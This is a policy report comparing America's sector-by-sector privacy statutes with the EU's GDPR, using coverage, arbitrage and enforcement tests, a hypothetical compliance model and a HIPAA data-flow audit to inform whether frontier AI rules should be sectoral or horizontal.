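# Sector-by-Sector or Horizontal Rules for Frontier AI: What the Record of Privacy Law Shows

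## The two designs and the terms of the comparison

Privacy law governs how companies, hospitals, schools and public bodies may collect, use and share information about people. The United States has mostly written it one industry at a time, with separate federal laws for health records, bank records, credit reports and a few other fields. The European Union has a single law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for almost all personal data, whoever holds it. Both designs have been in force long enough to leave a record that is useful to lawmakers facing a similar choice over the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They can leave AI to the regulators of each industry that uses it, or write rules for the models and their developers.

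### The American design

Lawyers call the American approach to privacy sectoral, meaning that its rules bind a named industry, kind of organisation or kind of record, usually under that sector's own regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025) explains that Congress has passed statutes aimed at particular industries and types of data, but has not adopted one law for most consumer data. A comprehensive privacy law, by contrast, covers personal data across most of the economy.

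The table lists six of the main federal statutes. Most of the detail on who must comply with them and who enforces them comes from an earlier briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *Data Protection Law* (March 2019).

| Field | Statute and year | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), 1970 | Credit reporting agencies, firms that supply them with information, and users of their reports | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB); consumers can also sue |
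| Education | Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), 1974 | Schools and other institutions that receive federal education money | Department of Education; no private suits |
| Video records | Video Privacy Protection Act (VPPA), 1988 | Video rental shops and streaming services | No agency; only private suits |
| Health | Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), 1996 | Health providers, insurers and clearinghouses (together "covered entities"), and their business associates | Department of Health and Human Services, and the Justice Department for crimes; no private suits |
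| Children | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), 1998 | Online services that target children under 13, or that know they are collecting a child's data | FTC and state attorneys general; no express right to sue |
| Finance | Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), 1999 | Financial institutions | CFPB, FTC and federal banking agencies; no private suits |

Nobody planned this list as a system. In *The Future of Privacy Regulation*, the Washington privacy lawyer Kirk Nahra (2022) calls much of it opportunistic. Congress protected video records after a newspaper published an article about a judicial nominee's rental history. HIPAA began as a response to concern about workers losing health insurance when they changed jobs, and GLBA's privacy provisions were part of a law that promoted mergers among financial firms. The limits of HIPAA, the main health privacy law, therefore reflect its origins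 in insurance rather than where health information travels.

The health statute protects health information only when certain types of organisation hold it. The law professor Daniel Solove explains in *Sectoral Omnibus Privacy Regulation* that American privacy statutes generally apply based on both the type of data and the type of organisation holding it. The same fact about a person's health can fall under different rules depending on whether a hospital, a technology company or a school holds it.

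Federal law is not purely sectoral, though. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most of the economy, and the FTC has used it to bring hundreds of privacy and data security cases, many against companies that broke their own published privacy promises. But the Congressional Research Service explains that the FTC can seek civil penalties under the Act only against a party that has violated an existing order, settlement or trade rule, and that the procedure for making such rules is so burdensome that by 2019 the agency had made none on data protection.

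### The European design

The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. In some circumstances that includes a device's IP address. The main duties fall on the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The controller's industry makes little difference, and the person the data describes need not be anyone's customer. W. Gregory Voss (2019), in *Obstacles to Transatlantic Harmonization of Data Privacy Law in Context*, gives the example of a householder whose security camera filmed people walking down the street. The footage counted as personal data under the GDPR's predecessor, even though no business was involved.

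A controller needs a legal basis before it does anything with personal data. Consent is the best known, and it must be specific, provable and open to withdrawal. Others include the need to perform a contract with the person, and the controller's "legitimate interests" where the person's interests do not outweigh them. People have a right to see their data, correct it, take it elsewhere, object to its use and in some cases have it erased.

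Each member state must have an independent supervisory authority. These authorities can investigate, issue reprimands, ban a use of data and impose fines. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases.

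Nahra treats the GDPR as the prototype of a "one size fits all" law, with slight modifications for sensitive data. Nahra sees this as a drawback because the HIPAA rules contain provisions designed around how a health system works, while the GDPR has little such nuance.

### How shared principles became different laws

The two designs have a common origin. The German state of Hesse passed the first European data protection act in 1970, and Sweden followed with a national law in 1973. In 1972 the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare set up a committee to study the harm that computerised records might do. The committee looked at both laws, and its 1973 report set out what became the Fair Information Practice Principles. In the summary that Voss reproduces, there should be no secret systems of personal records. People should be able to find out what a record about them contains and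 how it is used, correct mistakes, and stop information collected for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. Record keepers should make sure the data are reliable and guard against misuse.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States, built its non-binding 1980 privacy guidelines around the principles. The Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, did the same in a binding 1981 treaty, Convention 108. An observer at that point could reasonably have expected the laws to converge.

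The United States and the EU diverged in legal form. Congress passed the FCRA in 1970 and went on adding statutes for single fields, while leaving most other business to regulate itself. The EU adopted a directive in 1995 that required every member state to write the principles into national law for the whole economy. The GDPR, adopted in 2016 and applicable from 25 May 2018, replaced the directive with a single text that applies directly. Much of the world has followed the European approach. According to Voss, 134 countries had data privacy laws by April 2019, and the EU had heavily influenced many of those outside Europe.

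The reasons the United States did not follow are less certain. Voss points to a preference for leaving markets alone, the lobbying power of the technology industry, and constitutional differences. In the EU data protection is a fundamental right, whereas American privacy law is closer to consumer protection. Voss presents these as obstacles to a common transatlantic law, not as a tested explanation of the original split. They still matter when comparing results, because a legislature that trusts markets may well choose both sectoral laws and mild penalties, and the sectoral design would then appear to have caused the mild penalties.

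### Two meanings of "patchwork"

Critics often call American privacy law a patchwork, but they use the word in two ways. The Congressional Research Service uses it for federal statutes that differ from industry to industry. *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026) relays a technology trade association's warning about a growing patchwork of laws that differ from state to state. It helps to distinguish a rule's *subject* (whether it covers one sector or nearly all of them) from its *level* (whether a state, the federal government or the EU made it).

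State privacy laws show most clearly that the breadth of a law is separate from the level of government that passes it. California passed a privacy law in 2018 that covers most kinds of business, and other states followed. The Congressional Research Service counted 19 comprehensive state laws in August 2025, and Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont joined in 2026, bringing Jones's count to 23. These laws are less comprehensive than the name suggests, since all of them exempt data that HIPAA, GLBA and other federal statutes already cover, as Solove (2026) points out in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*. Congress has not passed a comprehensive federal law, and Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, reported in September that experts saw little prospect of it doing so this year.

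Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. A federal law that sets a "floor" lets states adopt stricter rules, while one that sets a "ceiling" does not. Most of the federal privacy statutes set floors. GLBA, for instance, requires banks to let customers opt out before sharing their data with outside companies, and California and Vermont went further by requiring customers to opt in. The FCRA is the main exception. Congress amended it in 1996 to displace more state laws, with the stated aim of avoiding conflicting rules.

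The two complaints call for different remedies. A company tired of complying with 23 state laws wants a federal ceiling. A ceiling alone would not help a person whose data no statute covers, because that person wants the law to cover more subjects. If a ceiling displaced the state laws without comparable federal rules to replace them, it would end the variation between states but leave more activity unregulated.

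Classifying AI laws requires the same two axes. Horizontal AI rules apply to AI models, systems or developers whatever the field of use. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, draws a related distinction between "horizontal" regulation, one law for the many effects AI can have, and "vertical" regulation, separate rules for particular applications or types of AI. It places the EU's AI Act closer to horizontal and China's rules on algorithms closer to vertical, but finds that neither is purely one or the other. "Vertical" here does not quite mean "sectoral", because a Chinese rule on recommendation algorithms covers a technique used in shopping, news and the dispatch of delivery drivers.

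A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable of these models. Laws usually identify frontier developers by computing power, revenue or both. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

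SB 53 is thus horizontal in subject but local in legal authority. It does not belong with HIPAA, though both are part of an American patchwork. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that New York and Illinois have also passed frontier laws, so any patchwork here is one of states rather than sectors. SB 53's effects are likely to extend beyond California. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices in carrying out the act will matter elsewhere in the United States and around the world.

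### Coverage, arbitrage, enforcement

This report compares the two designs using three tests. The coverage test identifies coverage gaps, which are activities that cause the same harm a law addresses but fall outside the law's terms. Finding these gaps mostly requires reading statutes closely, although the size of a gap depends on how much business takes place within it.

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a product, company or location so that a lighter regime applies, while the activity itself stays largely the same. It is harder to prove than a coverage gap, because a firm may fall outside a law without having tried to. Proving it requires evidence that the firm had a choice and some sign that the rules influenced it. The two designs also create different opportunities for arbitrage. Under sectoral rules, a firm may gain by changing what sort of organisation holds the data, while under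 the GDPR's one-stop-shop it may gain by choosing which country to put its European head office in.

The enforcement test applies only to those the law covers. An enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires of them and what they do. A country can do well on coverage but badly on enforcement if it writes one law for everybody and then gives the regulator too few staff to apply it. Fines are an imperfect measure of the gap because a regulator that issues none may have a compliant industry or may not be investigating.

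### Why a raw comparison misleads

The American and European privacy regimes differ in much besides their design, so differences in their results cannot be credited to design alone. One such difference is whether companies need consent before they use data (opt-in) or may use it until the person objects (opt-out). Most of the state laws let companies sell data or use it for targeted advertising until the consumer objects, but require consent before the use of sensitive data. The GDPR requires companies to have a legal basis before they use data, which is often, but not always, consent.

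State laws typically allow penalties of up to $7,500 per violation, and many require the attorney general to give the company a chance to fix the problem before suing. These penalties can add up across many consumers, so the per-violation limit isn't directly comparable to the GDPR's cap of 4% of turnover. Every EU country has a dedicated privacy regulator, while most states leave enforcement to an attorney general with many other duties. California also has a dedicated privacy agency.

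Two 2019 cases in Voss show how easily the size of a penalty can mislead. In January the French authority fined Google $57 million, more than twice the largest penalty the FTC had then obtained from a technology company over broken privacy commitments. Europe looked far stricter until July, when the FTC reached a $5 billion settlement with Facebook over breaches of an earlier order. Neither figure is good evidence for comparing sectoral and comprehensive law, because both regulators were using powers that cut across industries.

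A law's breadth also doesn't determine its default, meaning whether people must opt in or opt out. The VPPA is a sectoral law, and it requires opt-in consent before a video service discloses what a customer watched, with some exceptions. COPPA requires a parent's consent before a company collects a young child's data. The comprehensive state laws mostly use opt-out. If websites in Virginia turned out to track visitors more than websites in Germany, the breadth of the law would be a poor explanation, since both places have a broad one. The default, the penalties and the regulator would all be more likely explanations.

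This mixture allows some useful comparisons. GLBA and California's stricter financial privacy law apply to the same industry in the same country with different defaults, so a difference in results would be some evidence of the default's effect. Comparing a hospital bound by HIPAA with a health app outside it comes closer to isolating the effect of a sectoral law's boundary, because the two can operate in the same state, under the same courts and with the same customers. But hospitals and app makers are different businesses and would probably treat data differently even under identical rules.

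## Theory: what each design should be expected to do

Legal scholars debated the two designs long before anyone measured their results. Their arguments yield predictions about which firms a law will miss, how it will treat rivals, whom it will burden and whether people will comply.

### Tailored rules and general clauses

A legislature that writes a law for one industry can name that industry's practices. *Preemption and Privacy* (Schwartz, 2009) gives the example of the Video Privacy Protection Act (VPPA), whose exceptions to its ban on disclosure fit only the video business. A video shop may disclose customers' names and addresses if the customers had a chance to refuse and the list does not reveal video titles. It may disclose the subject matter of the videos only for marketing directly to the customer.

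Schwartz contrasts this with a bill that Senator Samuel Ervin introduced in 1974, which would have covered both government bodies and private organisations. It would have required them to handle only the personal information "necessary to accomplish a proper purpose of the organization". The owner of a video shop could not tell from that wording whether he was allowed to sell a customer list.

Congress cut the private sector out of Ervin's bill. Legislators doubted that companies posed much of a threat outside credit reporting, which already had its own statute. Schwartz calls this attitude "regulatory parsimony", a reluctance to legislate broadly under uncertainty. European legislators knew no more about where computing was going, but they thought prevention mattered more than the risk of getting the law wrong. The sectoral design therefore relies on the legislature to notice each new problem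 and legislate again.

Supporters of sector-by-sector rules expect them to pass quickly, since a narrow law needs agreement on only one problem. The Video Privacy Protection Act (VPPA) fits that expectation, but much of Schwartz's evidence is about states acting before Congress. California began requiring companies to tell people about data breaches in 2002, and 44 other states had followed by 2009, while Congress still could not agree on a bill. California's rule applied to businesses in general, so it is better evidence for state lawmaking than for sector-by-sector lawmaking.

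The case for expert regulators rests on a theory of privacy. *The Great Regulatory Dodge* (Nissenbaum, Strandburg and Viljoen, 2023) treats privacy as information flowing in line with the norms of a particular setting. Judging a flow requires knowing who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what type it is and on what terms it moves. A laboratory may properly send a patient's blood test to their doctor but not to their employer. On this view, a single rule for all settings will block some harmless flows and allow some harmful ones, especially if it relies on consent. Regulators who know the setting should do better. This prediction is hard to test because the tester must first decide which flows are appropriate.

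### When industries change shape

Sectoral laws mostly regulate a kind of organisation as a proxy for the activity that causes the harm. That works until other kinds of organisation take up the activity. Schwartz's example is the rule that telephone companies must get a customer's consent before sharing call records with certain business partners. Google faced no comparable rule for what it learned from searches, calendars and email. The law burdens the telephone company but not its rival, so it works rather like a subsidy to companies it doesn't cover. If this account is right, gaps should be widest where the statute is old and the technology has changed fastest.

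A firm in a regulatory gap has not necessarily engaged in arbitrage. Nissenbaum and colleagues use "dodge" for a range of cases. In a "scoping dodge", a company does much the same thing as covered firms but is not a type of company the statute names. For example, a fertility app that sells directly to consumers falls outside HIPAA. In an "exception dodge", a covered company concentrates on activities that the law exempts. They define a dodge as using legal openings to get round a law, which sounds deliberate, but they accept that a scoping dodge may simply emerge when technology separates an activity from the profession that used to carry it out.

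A useful test for distinguishing a coverage gap from arbitrage is whether the firm would have organised itself the same way if the law had never existed. An app maker that sells to consumers because they are its market is in a coverage gap. A hospital group that moved its app into a separate company to avoid HIPAA would be engaging in arbitrage.

Gaps and arbitrage also need different remedies. Redrafting a law around the activity closes a gap, and Nissenbaum and colleagues favour sectoral laws written this way. Arbitrage depends on how much lighter the other regime is and how much it costs to move there. A comprehensive law should remove most of the reward for changing what kind of organisation holds the data, though any exemption can still attract business.

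Sectoral law can also subject one firm to too many rules. Solove recalled in 2015 that about fifteen years earlier many American organisations had much preferred the sectoral approach. Each industry wanted rules suited to its own needs and had more influence over a law about itself, and some organisations were happy to fall into a gap where no law covered them. By 2015 many of those gaps had narrowed. Firms had expanded into one another's industries, and many were subject to a large number of overlapping laws, in some cases with dozens of federal and state regulators. Protection was still uneven. Student health records at a school clinic come under the education statute, FERPA, which Solove considers far weaker than HIPAA.

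Solove's evidence was experience of training organisations in privacy, not a survey, but Schwartz records a similar change of opinion. By 2006 Microsoft, Google, eBay and Procter & Gamble were among the companies backing a national privacy law, and the business coalition wanted one that would override stricter state laws. So at least part of their objection was to variation between states. Even if each law suits its industry well, a firm in several industries may have to follow twenty of them, and examining the statutes one at a time doesn't reveal that burden.

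### Who captures whom

Solove's remark about influence suggests another prediction, that an industry will come to control its own regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek out regulation and bend it to their advantage. Lancieri (2022), in *Narrowing Data Protection's Enforcement Gap*, writes that this is easier when the firms are few and want the same things, outsiders cannot follow the technical detail, the harm is spread thinly over many people, and the public is not paying attention. A regulator that oversees one industry seems especially exposed, because it deals with the same companies year after year and often hires from them. This closeness is also partly the source of the expertise that supporters of sectoral rules value.

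Ohm (2025), in *Focusing Privacy Law*, makes nearly the opposite argument about how laws get passed. A comprehensive bill affects every company that holds data, so every industry lobbies over it. Advocacy groups with small budgets cannot keep up, and many do little more than sign a joint letter. Ohm cites the Obama administration's proposed Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. One of its architects, Cameron Kerry, later complained that its drafters had diluted it to gain business support, failed to get that support, and also lost the support of civil society. A narrow bill threatens fewer companies and draws in groups that know the subject, as when children's organisations take part in rulemaking under COPPA.

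Both arguments can be right, because Ohm mostly describes how a law is made, while the worry about a captive regulator concerns what happens afterwards. A sectoral law might start out stricter than a comprehensive one and then weaken. Lancieri's conditions also hold in much of the data economy, where a few big platforms share an interest in collecting more data. Overseeing many industries therefore does not by itself protect a general privacy authority from capture.

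Ohm warns legislatures against writing more sectoral laws and prefers laws that attach to a sensitive type of data or a risky use of it, whoever the holder is. Illinois has regulated fingerprints and face scans this way since 2008, and Washington State passed a similar law for health data in 2023. These laws have specific rules, as sectoral statutes do, but their coverage doesn't depend on what industry a company belongs to. Legislatures therefore have options other than sectoral and comprehensive law.

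### One law for everybody

The main advantage expected of a comprehensive law is that it covers a new kind of business from the day it opens, without legislators having to notice the business and pass a statute about it. The law should also treat rivals alike, since a telephone company and a search engine with similar data would have similar duties.

The drawback of a horizontal law is vagueness, as in Ervin's bill. A legislature that writes for everyone cannot settle the details, so it leaves them to an agency. Ohm thinks the agency then leaves them to the companies, because it is short of staff and cannot see much of what goes on inside them. The agency can correct a company's interpretation of the rule, but in practice that interpretation is usually the only one. If Ohm is right, a law that covers every company on paper could amount to self-regulation.

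General wording helps a law cover new technology. But Schwartz still expects technology to undermine a comprehensive law's assumptions, and thinks such a law would be harder to amend than a sectoral one because so many interests could block a change. He compares it to the National Labor Relations Act, the main American statute on unions, which has changed little even as work has changed. Solove is just as doubtful that Congress will update the sectoral statutes, so slow amendment may not favor either design much. As they age, sectoral laws should fail to cover new firms, while comprehensive laws should cover them with rules that fit badly.

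Some compliance work, such as hiring a privacy officer or mapping where data goes, costs nearly as much for a small firm as for a large one. A hypothetical €500,000 programme would cost 5% of revenue for a firm with €10 million in revenue and 0.005% for one with €10 billion. Lancieri adds that limits on sharing data hurt firms that have little direct contact with consumers and must get their data from others. A comprehensive law could therefore strengthen the largest platforms even if they obey it. Sectoral laws also impose fixed costs, and a firm working in three regulated sectors may pay them three times, but a small firm outside the regulated sectors pays nothing.

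A comprehensive law also depends heavily on one enforcement system. If a general privacy authority is weak, enforcement suffers in every industry, whereas under sectoral laws bank examiners can keep enforcing financial privacy rules even if the Department of Education neglects student privacy. The GDPR has many authorities, but its one-stop-shop rule recreates this dependence in cross-border cases by giving one authority the lead.

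Countries can combine the designs. Schwartz notes that German law gives federal sectoral statutes precedence over the general data protection act. Staff at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reviewed twelve federal sectoral laws in *Preemption in US Federal Privacy Laws* and wrote that a comprehensive American law would almost certainly preserve most of them. The United States is therefore probably choosing between sectoral laws alone and sectoral laws with a general law underneath. Adding a general law should close gaps, but it would do less to reduce overlap, and a firm already covered by a sectoral law would have one more law to follow.

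### Why a firm would obey either kind of law

Everything so far concerns what the law requires, but Solove argues in *Enforcing Privacy Law* that enforcement is probably the most important part of an effective privacy law, and that scholars have neglected it. Lancieri's article is one of the fuller attempts to explain enforcement. Lancieri reviewed 26 studies of the GDPR and California's law and found no meaningful improvement in privacy in any of them. The article then asks what would make a company comply, and identifies three forces: markets, private lawsuits and regulators.

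Markets work through what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. Unhappy customers leave, or they complain and the company listens because they might leave. Lancieri uses British pubs to show how this can fail. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government asked pubs to record customers' names and telephone numbers, and some staff used the numbers to ask customers out. A customer who had given a number to several pubs could not tell which one to avoid, and a customer in a town with a single pub had nowhere else to go. The problem is worse online, because data passes through companies the customer has never heard of. Lancieri cites an estimate that an average American would need 244 hours a year to read every privacy policy they encounter.

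To win a lawsuit, a person must know that a violation took place, show who committed it and persuade a court that it did harm. Someone whose data was misused may fail at each of these steps, and the sum at stake may be too small to pay for a lawyer. Class actions can pool small claims, but many American companies make customers agree to private arbitration and give up the right to join a class action. California lets consumers sue for fixed damages over data breaches, which companies must disclose, but not over most of the hidden uses of data that its law restricts. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation but sets no minimum amount, and European claimants usually have less power than American ones to demand a company's internal documents.

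Regulators have to set standards, watch for violations and punish them. People complain about violations they can see, which saves the regulator much of the work of monitoring. Finding hidden violations takes technical staff, whom the industry can pay more, and governments may not want to fund the work. Secrecy also makes it easier for the industry to capture the regulator, because leniency is harder to spot.

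These problems affect both designs. A sectoral regulator may be somewhat better at detecting violations. A banking agency, for example, already examines banks for other reasons and could come across a privacy violation that a general authority would have to look for. The value of this advantage depends on how many firms the sectoral law leaves out.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm gains 10 million by breaking a privacy rule and that the fine is 50 million. A firm that cares only about money complies if the expected fine (the fine multiplied by the chance of detection) is larger than the gain, so here the chance of detection has to be above 20%.

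Suppose the fine for a violation is 50 million. A sectoral law covers 40% of firms, and its regulator catches 30% of violations. The expected fine is 15 million, which is more than the cost of compliance, so the covered firms comply and the law doesn't bind the rest. A comprehensive law covers all firms, but its authority catches only 5% of violations. The expected fine is 2.5 million, which is less than the cost of compliance, so no firm complies. If the same authority caught 25% of violations, the expected fine would be 12.5 million and all firms would comply.

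Suppose that covered firms can restructure to escape the sectoral law at a cost of 4 million. A firm that leaves keeps the gain of 10 million that it would give up by complying, so it ends up 6 million better off. All the covered firms therefore leave, and compliance falls to zero. The regulator is as competent as before, but it has no firms left to inspect and would report no violations.

The results are all-or-nothing because every firm has the same gain. The last column of the table shows the results when firms' gains are instead spread evenly between 0 and 20 million, with the same average.

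| Law | Chance of detection | Firms complying if all gain 10 million | Firms complying if gains vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral, no way out | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Comprehensive, weak authority | 5% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Comprehensive, strong authority | 25% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Sectoral, exit costs 4 million | 30% | 0% | 8% |

When gains vary across firms, the weak comprehensive law does better than a sectoral law that firms can leave cheaply, because only covered firms with less than 4 million to gain stay under the sectoral law. Staffing matters as much, because wider coverage without more inspectors doesn't raise compliance. If the sectoral regulator had to spread the same effort over the whole economy, its detection rate would drop from 30% to 12% and the expected fine would drop to 6 million. With varied gains, 30% of firms would comply, the same share as before, but with identical gains,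 none would.

The model leaves out several influences on compliance. Bad publicity adds to the penalty of a fine, but only when a violation is discovered. Professional norms work even when nobody is watching. Many doctors would keep a patient's secrets without HIPAA, so the model may understate compliance in sectors with strong professions. It may also understate what a community loses when the activity moves to companies without such norms. Lawsuits can raise both the chance of detection and the penalty. According to Ohm, the Illinois biometric law was little used for several years, until the state's supreme court clarified how broadly individuals could sue under it and lawyers began to file cases routinely.

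The calculation also counts every firm equally. If the 40% of firms covered by a sectoral law hold the most dangerous data, the law prevents more harm than its share of compliant firms suggests. The calculation also ignores the cost of detection. Raising detection from 5% to 25% could take much more than five times the staff if the remaining violations are better hidden. A legislature that will not pay for that might do more good by supervising a few industries well, provided that firms cannot easily leave those industries.

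## Legal audits: who falls outside the rules

A legal audit traces a real flow of personal data to identify which statute, if any, binds the holder at each step. Anyone with the statutes and a reasonably accurate description of the business can do one. It shows what each holder may lawfully do, but not how the holder actually treats the data, since an app with no legal duties may protect its users' data more carefully than a hospital with many.

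### One diagnosis, six holders

Suppose a hospital doctor in Ohio, a state without a comprehensive privacy law, diagnoses a patient with depression and prescribes an antidepressant. Over the next few months, the diagnosis, or information that plainly implies it, reaches five more parties.

| Holder | How the diagnosis gets there | Federal law on what the holder may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The doctor records it | HIPAA |
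| Insurer | The hospital files a claim for payment | HIPAA |
| Pharmacy discount service | The patient looks up the drug and uses a coupon | FTC Act and the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule |
| Therapy app | The patient answers a questionnaire about symptoms | FTC Act; HIPAA only if the service bills insurers electronically or works for a covered entity |
| Data broker | The broker buys the data or infers the condition from purchases | FTC Act; the FCRA only if the data serve decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and the like |
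| Advertiser | The advertiser rents a list or targets an audience | FTC Act |

A hospital can send a diagnosis to an insurer without the patient's consent, because HIPAA permits disclosures for payment, and the insurer then has HIPAA duties of its own. Savage and Savage (2020), in *Doctors Routinely Share Health Data Electronically Under HIPAA*, worked through twelve transfers of this kind to determine who is responsible for a later leak. The recipient is generally responsible, unless it is working for the sender. These rules cover each transfer as long as every recipient is a covered entity or a business associate, meaning a contractor that handles patient data for a covered entity.

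HIPAA's protection can end when a patient asks the hospital to send her record to an app she has chosen. The hospital is allowed to share the record with another doctor, but it is required to send it to her app. It is not liable under HIPAA for what the app does next, and HIPAA does not bind the app unless the developer is a covered entity or works for one. Savage and Savage wrote to reassure nervous doctors, and they have a point, since patients have a right to their own records. Even so, federal law can compel a hospital to give a diagnosis to a company with no health privacy duties.

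McGraw and Mandl (2021), in *Privacy protections to encourage use of health-relevant digital data*, explain that when a patient's record crosses the software link from hospital to app, authority over it passes instantly from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to the FTC. HIPAA protection depends on who holds the data, so it can cover facts that aren't medical. For example, whether a patient owns a home helps predict whether she will take her medicine, and if a hospital uses that fact in her care, HIPAA protects it. Her blood test results lose HIPAA protection once they are in the app.

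HIPAA can cover some of the health information a company holds but not the rest. Google has handled patient records for Ascension, a large hospital group, as a business associate with HIPAA duties, but it has no such duties over what the same patients type into its search engine.

A rule that applies only to certain holders of data works well enough while the data stay with them. But digital records are easy to copy, and the holder's duties do not pass to whoever receives the copy. HIPAA also stops covering records once a hospital or insurer has removed the identifying details to the law's standard, so it can sell what remains. McGraw and Mandl report that such sales are frequent and that buyers can still link the records into profiles of individuals.

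### A report six years late

Congress noticed the gap early. A 2009 law told HHS to work with the FTC and recommend within a year what to do about health information outside HIPAA. The report came out in July 2016. ProPublica's *Health Gadgets and Apps Outpace Privacy Protections, Report Finds* recorded that it was supposed to be complete in 2010, and that it still contained no specific recommendations. When ProPublica asked why, an official replied that readers could draw their own conclusions. (Lucia Savage, the later co-author of the analysis of transfers above, was then chief privacy officer of the HHS office that led the work.)

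HHS's *Examining Oversight of the Privacy & Security of Health Data* compared hospitals and insurers with makers of fitness trackers, health apps and online patient communities. A patient can demand a copy of her hospital record, but no federal law clearly gave her the same right against the maker of her tracker. HIPAA restricts the use of her data for marketing, while an app user depends on terms of service that the company can change. HIPAA's security standards had no equivalent for the apps. HHS also found that developers were often unsure where HIPAA stopped applying, and thought this uncertainty might be discouraging useful products.

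HHS probably understated the gap because it left out data from which someone could infer a health condition, such as location records. Much of the data that brokers and advertisers use is of this kind. HHS did include one small test of voluntary guidelines as an alternative to legislation. A trade association had published privacy guidelines for wearables in 2015, and by July 2016 HHS could not identify a single company that had adopted them. That result is discouraging, although companies had had only about a year to adopt the guidelines.

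Congress has still not extended HIPAA to these companies, while other federal policy has moved more data outside the law's protection. In 2020 HHS finalised rules under the 21st Century Cures Act that stop hospitals and doctors from withholding records from apps that patients choose. Hospital groups and a major supplier of record systems objected that the apps were unregulated. They had commercial reasons to resist, and critics have accused some of them of hoarding data, but McGraw and Mandl point out that neither agency behind the rules had any authority over the apps. More recently, people have begun typing their symptoms into consumer chatbots, most of which HIPAA also does not cover.

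### The Federal Trade Commission as backstop

For the discount service, the app, the broker and the advertiser, the main remaining rule is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

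Section 5 covers most industries, but McGraw and Mandl note that it excludes banks, savings and loans, federal credit unions, common carriers such as airlines, and, generally, nonprofits and insurers. HIPAA covers health insurers and GLBA covers banks, but nothing similar covers a nonprofit outside the health system. An app from a patients' charity may therefore be less accountable under federal law than one from a start-up.

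Two cases from early 2023 match steps on the patient's route. One involves GoodRx, a drug coupon service. The FTC alleged that GoodRx had promised users never to share their health information with advertisers, then sent details of their medicines and conditions to Facebook, Google and others. According to the complaint, in 2019 GoodRx compiled lists of people who had bought particular drugs, including heart and blood pressure medicines, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook to target them with health advertisements. The company's telehealth page also carried a seal suggesting that GoodRx complied with HIPAA.

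The FTC needed a rule to seek a fine for a first offence. It chose the Health Breach Notification Rule, which dates from the same 2009 law as the late report and requires companies that keep personal health records outside HIPAA to tell users about a breach. The FTC read "breach" to include the company's own unauthorised sharing of data, though most readers had taken it to mean hackers or lost laptops. GoodRx agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty, about 0.2% of its 2022 revenue, in the first case the FTC had brought under the rule.

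BetterHelp, which sells online counselling, asked new customers about their mental health and assured them that their answers would stay private. The FTC alleged that the company gave email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. It also alleged that BetterHelp told Facebook which people had been in therapy before so that Facebook could look for similar people. The FTC relied on Section 5 alone, and the settlement provided $7.8 million in partial refunds to customers rather than a fine. Neither company admitted the allegations, and both accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising.

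The FTC backstop reaches companies outside HIPAA, and the BetterHelp payment was not trivial. But HIPAA would have restricted the sharing before it happened, while the FTC acted years afterwards. The cases were also easier because each company had made a privacy promise. Had GoodRx disclosed the sharing somewhere in a long privacy policy, the deception claim would have been much weaker. The FTC did argue in both cases that sharing health data for advertising without consent was unfair whatever the company had promised. If courts accepted that argument, it would come close to a general consent rule for health data, but no court had to rule on it because both companies settled.

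In 2024 the FTC amended the breach rule to state explicitly that it applies to health apps. This settles most of the doubt about services like GoodRx, at least until someone challenges the agency's reading in court. The rule still only requires companies to notify people of unauthorised disclosures, and doesn't specify which uses of a diagnosis are acceptable.

### Data brokers and a bankrupt genetics company

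A data broker, which collects and sells information about people it has no dealings with, is a harder case because it has usually promised those people nothing, so there is little to call deceptive. The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to a broker whose data are used to help decide whether someone gets a loan, an insurance policy or a job. The Act does not normally cover a list of people with depression sold for marketing. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed treating many more brokers as credit reporting agencies, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025 under new leadership.

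Companies do business in this gap. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data* (2023), Joanne Kim of Duke University asked 37 brokers to sell her such data, and 11 were willing and able to do so. Her study goes beyond a legal audit because it records what firms offered, though an offer to a researcher does not prove who else buys the data.

Congress has closed part of the gap. Since 2024 federal law has barred brokers from selling sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or to companies those countries control. Domestic advertisers can still buy the same data. The FTC has brought unfairness claims against some brokers, as in its 2024 case over X-Mode's sale of location data that could reveal visits to clinics. These claims don't require a broken promise, but the FTC has to bring them one company at a time.

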